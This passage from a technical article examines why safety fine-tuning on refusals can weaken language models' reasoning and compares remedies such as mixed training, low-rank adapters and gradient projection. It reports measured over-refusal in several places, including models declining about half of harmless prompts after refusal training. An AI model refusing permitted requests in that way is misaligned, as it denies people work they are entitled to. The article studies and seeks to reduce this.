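In NuminaMath, the rows that the gradient filter removed more often contained Python errors. Deleting failed solutions could plausibly improve a model's mathematics for reasons unrelated to safety. The researchers stress that these patterns are only suggestive, and they did not test removing the errors alone.

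There is also some evidence that the longer training on the unfiltered dataset did harm. Bekbayev and colleagues first trained their models for three epochs, but went back to one because quality declined after the first. The comparison isn't exact, because extra epochs repeat the same rows, while the unfiltered dataset had more rows.

This explanation can account for some or all of the 2023 gap, but it doesn't apply to the Safety Tax experiment, where the researchers removed no data.

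### Safety updates that conflict with reasoning

The last explanation is that refusals and reasoning depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes refusals more likely may also make correct reasoning less likely.

Let $L_R$ be the model's loss on reasoning problems and $L_S$ its loss on safety data, with gradients $g_R$ and $g_S$. Each gradient points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. A step of safety training therefore moves the parameters the opposite way, by $\Delta\theta = -\eta g_S$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the reasoning loss changes as follows:

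$$L_R(\theta + \Delta\theta) - L_R(\theta) \approx g_R \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\, g_S \cdot g_R$$

If the dot product $g_S \cdot g_R$ is positive, safety training also improves reasoning. If it is negative, the gradients conflict and the reasoning loss rises. If it is zero, the step has no first-order effect. Sun and colleagues use this expression to define the safety tax of a single training step. (Many of the experiments used AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter, so an exact calculation would use the actual step instead of $-\eta g_S$.)

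#### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has only two parameters and its reasoning loss is $L_R = 2\theta_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2$. At the point $(0.5, 1)$, the loss is 1 and the gradient is $(2, 1)$. If the safety gradient is $(-1, 1)$, the dot product of the two gradients is $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -1$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that the reasoning loss will rise by 0.1.

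The step takes the parameters to $(0.6, 0.9)$, where the loss is 1.125. The additional 0.025 comes from the curvature of the loss, which the first-order formula leaves out.

Now suppose the step also includes reasoning data with weight $\beta$. The first-order change becomes

$$-\eta\left(g_S \cdot g_R + \beta \lVert g_R \rVert^2\right)$$

In the example, $\lVert g_R \rVert^2$ is 5. With $\beta = 1$, the reasoning loss falls by about 0.4 instead of rising by 0.1, and any $\beta$ above 0.2 prevents a first-order rise. This plausibly explains why refusals do so little damage in mixed training, where training on the other data keeps correcting the model.

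Sequential training has no such correction, but the first-order formula doesn't fully describe it either. A model that has just finished reasoning training should be near a minimum of its reasoning loss, where $g_R$ is close to zero. The first safety step then has almost no first-order effect on that loss, whatever the step's direction.

In the example, the reasoning loss has its minimum at $(0, 0)$. From there, the same safety step leads to $(0.1, -0.1)$ and raises the reasoning loss from 0 to 0.025, entirely because of curvature. The reasoning gradient is now $(0.4, -0.1)$, and its dot product with the safety gradient is $-0.5$. A second identical step raises the loss by another 0.075. The conflict appears only after the model has started to drift, so measuring a conflict during training doesn't prove that the conflict started the damage.

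#### Why repetition could make drift worse

Refusals resemble one another more than ordinary answers do, so their updates tend to point in similar directions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much gradients concentrate in a few directions when the same harmless prompts are paired with helpful answers or with refusals. The score was 0.29 for the helpful answers and 0.57 for the refusals.

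A hundred equal steps move the parameters 100 step lengths if they all point in the same direction, but only about 10 if their directions are unrelated, because the distance then grows with the square root of the number of steps. This may be why a thousand copies of one thought do so much damage, and why rewriting the copies helps. It would also explain why a higher learning rate seems to increase the loss.

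#### Evidence for a conflict

Measurements of model activations suggest at most a mild conflict between reasoning and refusal. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compared the direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning with the direction that separates refusal from compliance. The two were consistently opposed in the middle and later layers of both models tested, but the average absolute cosine was only about 0.13, where 1 would mean fully aligned or fully opposed. This is indirect evidence about training, because it compares activations rather than gradients.

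Gradients are hard to compare in large models because any two directions in a space with billions of dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of about 0.006 across all parameters even when correlations were significant. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out a conflict.

Another approach is to remove the conflict and see whether reasoning improves. Sun and colleagues trained R1-7B with reinforcement learning and cancelled the part of each safety update that opposed the reasoning gradient. The model scored 93.06 on MATH500 with this correction and 90.60 without it, a gap of about 12 problems. Even with the correction, it solved 56 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 66 before safety training. Both differences could be due to chance.

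The reverse problem, in which ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety, provides clearer evidence. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model that initially resisted every attack. After the model was trained on 100 random harmless examples, 83.0 percent of attacks succeeded. When it was trained instead on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, 54.2 percent succeeded. Conflict made the damage worse, but general drift did a lot of damage without it. Safety training may affect reasoning in the same way.

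Ordinary chat models don't always lose much reasoning ability after safety training. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, SFT on 10,000 safety examples lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 71.1 to 70.0 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 73.5 to 72.0. Neither model's GPQA score fell. Scores on the instruction-following test IFEval fell more, by 10.2 and 7.0 points respectively. The paper treats gradient conflict as one of several causes of such losses. Others include the choice of data and the way the model learns when to refuse.

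### Matching symptoms to causes

A single model can show several of these symptoms, and some causes overlap. For example, one fixed thought is short, repetitive and foreign to the model. The checks in the last column help separate the causes.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Some test answers are refusals, but accuracy on the other questions is unchanged | The model declines questions it could answer | Ask the declined questions again with a different prompt |
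| Thoughts on test problems are much shorter, and problems with many steps suffer most | The model has learned to think less | Compare refusals with and without thoughts, keeping the rest of the data the same |
| The loss shrinks when the model rewrites the same refusals | The original text was foreign or too repetitive | Have another model rewrite them with as much variety |
| Removing random rows, or poor rows without refusals, raises the score just as much | Other bad data or longer training lowered the score | Match the number of steps and add a random-removal arm |
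| The loss grows with the number of refusals, however they are worded | The answers teach nothing or encourage passivity | Replace them with equally uninformative answers that don't refuse |
| The loss grows with the learning rate and shrinks when reasoning data is mixed in | Safety updates conflict with reasoning or cause general drift | Track the reasoning loss throughout safety training |
| The score falls below chance or changes sharply with another grader | The scorer can't read the answers | Regrade the saved answers and count the unreadable ones |

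## Adding refusals while keeping reasoning

The approach with the best support so far is to train on a small set of refusals, at least as many harmless requests that resemble the refused ones, and good reasoning data, all in a single run. If the model has already been trained to reason, adding the refusals with a low-rank adapter is the easiest way to protect its reasoning. More elaborate algorithms also keep reasoning scores high, but it's unclear how much they add.

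### How many refusals to add

A model that has had safety training needs very few refusals to start refusing again. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-7B on ten examples from each of three safety datasets and compared the results with those from training on the full datasets.

| Safety data | Examples | Safe answers (average of three tests) | Harmful answers on BeaverTails | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
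|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 55.1% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 5.7% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 3.1% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 17.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 28.8% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 40.0% | 81.2% |

Ten examples produced most of the gain in safety. The researchers conclude that safety training mainly reactivates knowledge the model already has. This is plausible for s1.1-7B, which comes from a chat model that gave safe answers 82.8 percent of the time on the same tests. A base model without that history would probably need more examples.

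The models trained on ten examples showed severe over-refusal, answering between 30 and 52 percent of harmless prompts, while the untrained model answered all of them. Ten refusals can teach a model to refuse, but they teach it almost nothing about which prompts it should still answer. The tables for these runs also don't include reasoning scores, so the evidence for using few refusals is indirect and comes from the larger DirectRefusal runs, in which reasoning fell as examples were added.

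More safety data tends to make over-refusal worse. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three chat models on GSM8K, and the safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. Safety also depended on the source of the data. A few examples from the Aegis dataset made the models much safer, while larger shares of BeaverTails made them less safe.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) searched for the best mix of safety examples and examples meant to prevent over-refusal, trying 1,000 to 1,400 of the first and 600 to 1,400 of the second. Using 1,200 of each gave the best balance between the rates of unsafe answers and over-refusal. The search used only those two rates, so it doesn't show which mix is best for reasoning.

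### What to pair them with

Fine-tuning data that contains refusals also needs harmless requests that resemble the refused ones. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAlign*, tested this on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as search engines and email. They listed 240 sequences of actions common in misuse, then used the same sequences to write both harmful and harmless requests. They also wrote harmless but borderline requests, such as ones about security testing or medical research.

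Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full dataset raised its refusal rate on harmful tasks from 21.6 to 85.8 percent. Its score on harmless tasks also rose, from 53.4 to 64.2 percent. When the researchers left out the harmless examples they had written, the model scored only about 35 percent on harmless tasks and refused more of them.

Part of this difference arises because the harmless examples also show how to complete tasks, so a model trained without them gets less practice. But its score of 35 percent is also far below the untuned model's 53.4 percent, a gap of more than three standard errors with 176 test tasks. The refusals therefore seem to have done damage that the harmless examples prevented. The training data still included 4,010 ordinary tool-use examples from other datasets, so ordinary data may be a poor substitute for harmless examples that resemble harmful requests.

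The R1-ACT runs also suggest that including harmless examples reduces over-refusal. The ten-example sample happened to contain only harmful requests, and it caused much more over-refusal than the full dataset, which has 100 harmless examples. DirectRefusal and STAR-1 have no harmless examples, and training on even 1,000 examples from either dataset left the model refusing about half of the harmless prompts.

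The best ratio is less certain. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained reasoning models on 2,500 unsafe requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, and WildJailbreak is also close to an even split. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, varied the share of unsafe prompts in a dataset of fixed size and got the best overall balance at 25 percent. With only unsafe prompts, no attacks succeeded, but over-refusal rose sharply and general scores fell. (The other 75 percent in that experiment included general tasks as well as lookalikes.)

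Changing the wording of the refusals can also limit over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* found that giving only a reason, without a fixed statement of refusal, kept its advantage as the safety data increased from 256 examples to 512, 1,024 and 2,048.

### When to train them

A fair test of timing would compare mixing safety data into a model's reasoning data with training the same model on the same safety data afterwards. No study seems to have done this for refusals, but two studies of s1.1-7B come close because both used STAR-1.

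When Xie and colleagues trained the finished reasoning model on all 1,000 STAR-1 examples, it lost 8.6 points on GPQA Diamond and 27.1 on MATH500. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, instead went back to the chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and repeated the reasoning training with STAR-1 examples mixed into the 1,000 reasoning examples. They tried several amounts of safety data and reported no loss on either benchmark. With 50 safety examples, about 5 percent of the mix, the model refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests.

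The comparison favours mixing, but the two studies differed in more than timing. Xie and colleagues limited the thought and answer to a combined 5,000 tokens, while Yong and Bach allowed 8,000 for the thought alone, and the training settings may have differed too. Yong and Bach's main results also leave out over-refusal. Their model's safety was somewhat fragile, since about 37 percent of its safe responses still contained reasoning that tried to excuse the harmful request.

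Mixing general data into safety training protects reasoning only if the general data is good enough. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, with and without 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset. Both models lost more on MMLU when the chat data was included, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6 on GPQA, compared with 34.2 after training on the safety data alone. The chat data also diluted the safety training, lowering Qwen's score on the safety test StrongREJECT from 90.5 to 70.4.

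These models had already been trained extensively to follow instructions, so training on the UltraFeedback answers may have replaced better behavior. A developer adding refusals to a finished model should therefore mix in data similar to what the model learned to reason from, rather than whatever chat data is available.

Later training can also change the apparent effect of mixing. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared SFT on a mix of reasoning data and data without chains of thought with SFT on the two in sequence. The mixed model had the lowest accuracy before reinforcement learning but the highest afterward. The experiment had no safety data, but it suggests that developers who plan to use reinforcement learning should compare the arms after that stage too.

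#### Training safety earlier

Zhao and colleagues moved the safety data to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. The base model wrote its own reasoning for both safety and general prompts, and a judge model filtered out poor examples. The table shows the results of using the same reasoning data in different ways for Qwen3-4B.

| Use of the data | Successful attacks | Average of seven general benchmarks |
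|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.8% | 68.9 |
| Mid-training | 7.5% | 74.7 |
| Mid-training, then ordinary SFT | 5.4% | 74.6 |

Mid-training looks much better than SFT on both measures. The difference must come from how each stage trained the model. For example, the mid-training loss covers every token, including the prompt, whereas SFT usually trains only on the answer. The comparison is useful evidence for the mid-training recipe as a whole, but it doesn't show that training earlier is better in general.

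An early safety stage is practical only if its effects survive later training, and here they mostly did. After SFT on general data alone, 7.6 percent of attacks succeeded against the mid-trained 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 5.5 percent after SFT on a balanced mix.

The same study has a reassuring result for developers who can't change mid-training. The researchers ran SFT directly on three base models with about 10,000 examples, and safety examples alone gave average general scores at least as high as general examples alone (51.9 against 51.1, 66.2 against 59.4, and 72.7 against 70.7). The models themselves had written the reasoning in those examples. These averages exclude the two mathematics benchmarks, so they only partly measure reasoning.

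### How far to let the weights move

If safety training has to come last, the developer can limit how much it changes the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. A 5,000 by 14,000 matrix has 70 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has 19,000.

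#### An adapter that learned nothing

Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal for 15 epochs with rank-16 QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights in 4-bit form.

| Training | Reasoning average | Safe answers | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| QLoRA, original refusals | 58.0 | 38.3% | 56.8% |
| QLoRA, rewritten refusals | 59.2 | 98.7% | 4.7% |

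Fine-tuning on the original refusals left the model's reasoning intact, but the model still helped with harmful requests as readily as before. That run therefore provides little evidence about whether adapters protect reasoning.

The result is also strange because ten of the same refusals were enough to change the model in full fine-tuning, yet here the scores on all three safety tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro match the untrained model's to the decimal. A fault in the training or testing, such as a missing adapter, seems more likely than a dataset that can't be learned this way.

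With the rewritten data, in which the refusals were in the model's own words, the model became safe and lost no measurable reasoning ability. Full fine-tuning on the same data had lowered its reasoning performance by about 9 points.

#### Adapters of rank 1

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, ran a better test of adapters. They trained R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B on DirectRefusal, either with full fine-tuning for five epochs or with a rank-1 adapter for ten. After every epoch, they measured safety and performance on AIME24, GPQA and two programming benchmarks, sampling eight answers per question. They could therefore compare the methods at similar levels of safety, so an adapter wouldn't seem better just because it had learned nothing from the refusals.

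The adapters and full fine-tuning made the models about equally safe, but full fine-tuning clearly weakened their reasoning. With the adapters, reasoning scores stayed close to the original. Some fell slightly, such as R1-14B's on programming and R1-8B's on AIME24, while R1-7B's rose slightly.

Rank-1 adapters did as well as higher-rank ones, or nearly as well. The adapter worked best on the up-projection, one of three matrices in each layer's feed-forward block. In R1-14B, adapting only layers 17 to 32 of the 48 worked almost as well as adapting all of them, while adapting only early or late layers gave worse results.

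The researchers' explanation is that refusing takes a change in very few directions. Full fine-tuning changed most layers in the equivalent of 40 to 100 directions, many of them presumably unnecessary. They also analysed a simple linear model, in which the damage to the original skill is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{ft}}}{d}$$

Here $r_{\text{ft}}$ is the rank the new task needs, $d$ is the number of directions over which the original skill is spread, and $C$ is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. If refusals need rank 1 and reasoning is spread over 100 directions, a rank-8 adapter would damage reasoning by at most 7 percent of $C$. But the analysis assumes that the two tasks depend on perpendicular parts of the input, which rules out much of the possible conflict between them.

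Adapters don't always work this well. Lee and colleagues found an average loss of 1.5 points with LoRA and the same DirectRefusal data, and some of their models refused far too many harmless requests. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't measure over-refusal, so their models may have had the same problem.

The evidence on LoRA for ordinary chat models conflicts. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) recommends it as a safety patch for them but doesn't extend the claim to reasoning models. However, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found no good trade-off for a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, and in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, LoRA lowered instruction-following scores more than full fine-tuning did. A LoRA adapter is worth trying first on a finished reasoning model, but its effects on a chat model need to be tested separately.

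### Removing the conflict from each update

Gradient projection lets all the weights move but removes the part of each safety update that would directly affect chosen skills. The version in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* works as follows:

1. Choose a small reference dataset for each skill to protect, and calculate the gradient of the model's loss on each one.
2. Convert these gradients into perpendicular directions of length 1, called $u_1, \dots, u_m$, dropping any that nearly duplicate another.
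3. Calculate the safety gradient $g_S$ for the next batch and subtract its component along each direction:

$$\tilde g_S = g_S - \sum_{j=1}^{m}(g_S \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

4. Update the parameters with $\tilde g_S$ instead of $g_S$.
5. Recalculate the reference gradients at intervals, because they change as the model does. The researchers did this every 30 steps in SFT.

In the earlier two-parameter example, the reasoning gradient was $(2, 1)$ and the safety gradient was $(-1, 1)$. Projection changes the safety gradient to $(-0.6, 1.2)$, which is perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1, the reasoning loss rises from 1 to 1.014 instead of 1.125, and the step keeps 90 percent of its first-order progress on safety. The remaining rise comes from curvature, which projection does not account for.

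The table shows the results for SFT on 10,000 safety examples.

| Model | Test | Before | Plain SFT | SFT with LoRA | SFT with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 71.1 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| | GPQA | 22.9 | 24.6 | 24.9 | 25.6 |
| | IFEval | 67.3 | 57.1 | 51.2 | 60.3 |
| | StrongREJECT (safety) | 56.6 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
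| | GPQA | 34.2 | 34.2 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| | IFEval | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| | StrongREJECT (safety) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 87.4 |

Projection gave both models higher scores than plain SFT on all three general tests, but left them slightly less safe. The clearest gain was Qwen's 5.7 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. That gain is about 2.7 times its standard error, assuming the typical correlation between the models' answers.

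The MMLU gains are weaker evidence. Every MMLU score in the study is consistent with a sample of 1,400 questions, and a sample that size would make the gains of 0.9 and 1.2 points no larger than their standard errors. Plain SFT didn't lower GPQA scores, so projection had no loss to repair there. These results show that the method can protect instruction following, but they are a poor test of whether it would prevent the large losses seen in reasoning models.

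In runs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, a reference set for truthfulness protected factual recall but did less for instruction following. A developer who wants to protect mathematics should therefore include mathematics problems in the reference set. The sets can be small, since results were broadly similar with 50 to 200 examples per skill.

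Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and 4 hours 5 minutes for SFT with added chat data. It also requires changes to the training code, whereas an adapter usually doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so it avoids much of the problem of training on text the model didn't write. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning gives reasoning models a better balance of safety and reasoning than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. But it can still teach a model to think less. In early runs for *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), models trained only on harmful prompts quickly earned nearly the maximum reward, and their responses became much shorter. The researchers mixed in harmless prompts to preserve reasoning.

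Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², combines this kind of mixing with gradient projection. It starts with SFT on 100 STAR-1 prompts, which teaches the model to assess a request before answering. The researchers then select problems that are moderately difficult for the model, because it learns nothing from problems it always solves.

In the main stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average (a method called GRPO). For a harmful prompt, GPT-4o grades four things:

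- whether the thought assesses the request's safety
- whether the thought and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the thought and answer agree
- whether the refusal offers useful alternatives

For mathematics, the reward depends on the final answer, and for programming, on running the code.

Each update combines the safety gradient $g_S$ with the reasoning gradient $g_R$. If their dot product is negative, the method first corrects the safety gradient:

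$$\tilde g_S = g_S - \frac{\min(0,\; g_S \cdot g_R)}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R$$

If the gradients agree, the formula leaves $g_S$ unchanged, so safety training can still help reasoning. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* removes the shared component whether the gradients agree or conflict.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | General average before | General average after |
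|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| R1-7B | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| R1-14B | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 |

The general average covers AIME24, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval and MMLU. Chance alone could explain each of the three changes in this average. (The paper gives R1-14B's starting safety average as 65.8, but its eight listed scores average 60.8.) The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

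It's less clear how much SAVeR²'s extra components add. Plain GRPO with a single safety reward left R1-7B at 61.8, 3.1 points below SAVeR², a gap of about one and a half standard errors. In the same tests, the method from *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* changed the three models' averages by only +0.1, −2.0 and −0.8 points, though all three ended up less safe than they did with SAVeR².

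SAVeR² training raised the share of harmless prompts that R1-7B refused from 4.7 to 47.7 percent when the training data included no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Adding such prompts reduced the share to 22.3 percent but lowered the safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without these prompts, so the reasoning scores in the table apparently belong to the model that refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

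The method also takes a lot of compute. Training the smaller models took up to 160 steps on eight H200 processors, with GPT-4o grading the safety answers, and training the largest model took 1,024 processors. For most developers, mixed SFT or an adapter is a better first choice.

### A plan for 100,000 rows

Suppose a developer has 100,000 rows of good instruction and reasoning data, has already removed the unwanted refusals, and can still train the model on the whole dataset. The plan below starts with a small number of refusals and adds more only if necessary. Its counts and limits are reasonable starting points and do not come from an experiment.

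The developer first collects 2,500 harmful requests, some written as jailbreaks, and 5,000 harmless requests that resemble them. The model being trained, or a closely related one, writes the answers. If it's a reasoning model, each refusal includes actual reasoning about the request. A person reads a few hundred answers to catch any that refuse harmless requests or help with harmful ones.

| Arm | Ordinary rows | Refusals | Harmless lookalikes |
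|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small dose | 99,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Large dose | 95,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Lookalikes only | 95,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

Safety rows replace randomly chosen ordinary rows, so every arm has the same number of rows and training steps. The experiment starts with the first two arms. The large dose is necessary only if the small one doesn't make the model safe enough. The last arm is necessary only if the large dose weakens reasoning, to test whether the refusals or the other changes to the data caused the loss.

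#### What to measure

The developer tests reasoning on GSM8K, the full MATH test set and BBH, about 12,800 questions in total, and measures how far accuracy falls compared with the arm without safety data. The developer also counts refusals, unreadable answers and answers that reach the token limit, so that they aren't mistaken for weaker reasoning.

To measure safety and over-refusal, the developer tests the model on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts from sources not used for the training data. The developer holds back a second set of each until the end.

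Three runs per arm should be about enough if the pooled reasoning score has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs. If it's 1 point, each arm needs about eight. If that many runs cost too much, the developer can compare the arms on a smaller model from the same family and then confirm the chosen arm on the full-sized model.

#### When to stop

The developer accepts the first arm that meets all three conditions:

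- **Reasoning:** the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the loss is below 2 points.
- **Safety:** the whole interval for safe answers to harmful prompts is above 95 percent.
- **Over-refusal:** the whole interval for refusals of harmless prompts is below 5 percent.

A high score on one condition can't make up for failing another, as it could in an average.

The results below are invented to show how the rule works. (The last two columns allow only for the choice of prompts. A real analysis should add the variation between runs.)

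| Arm | Loss of reasoning, in points | Safe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dose | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.6) | 93.0% (91.4 to 94.6) | 2.4% (1.5 to 3.3) | Not safe enough, so try the large dose |
| Large dose | 0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) | 98.0% (97.1 to 98.9) | 6.5% (5.0 to 8.0) | Too cautious, so replace 2,500 more ordinary rows with lookalikes |
| Large dose, 5,000 lookalikes | 0.4 (−1.0 to 1.8) | 97.2% (96.2 to 98.2) | 3.1% (2.0 to 4.2) | Accept |

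If an arm fails on reasoning and its interval includes both zero and 2 points, the developer should do more runs. If the whole interval is above zero, the developer should regrade the answers and check the refusals' wording and thoughts before changing the amount of data.

The accepted arm must then pass once more on the unused prompts, because repeated testing on the same prompts makes a lucky pass more likely. If two rounds of changes to the large dose don't produce an arm that passes, the developer should stop adjusting the counts and try a different method, such as training a low-rank adapter on the model without safety data. The adapter must meet the same three conditions.
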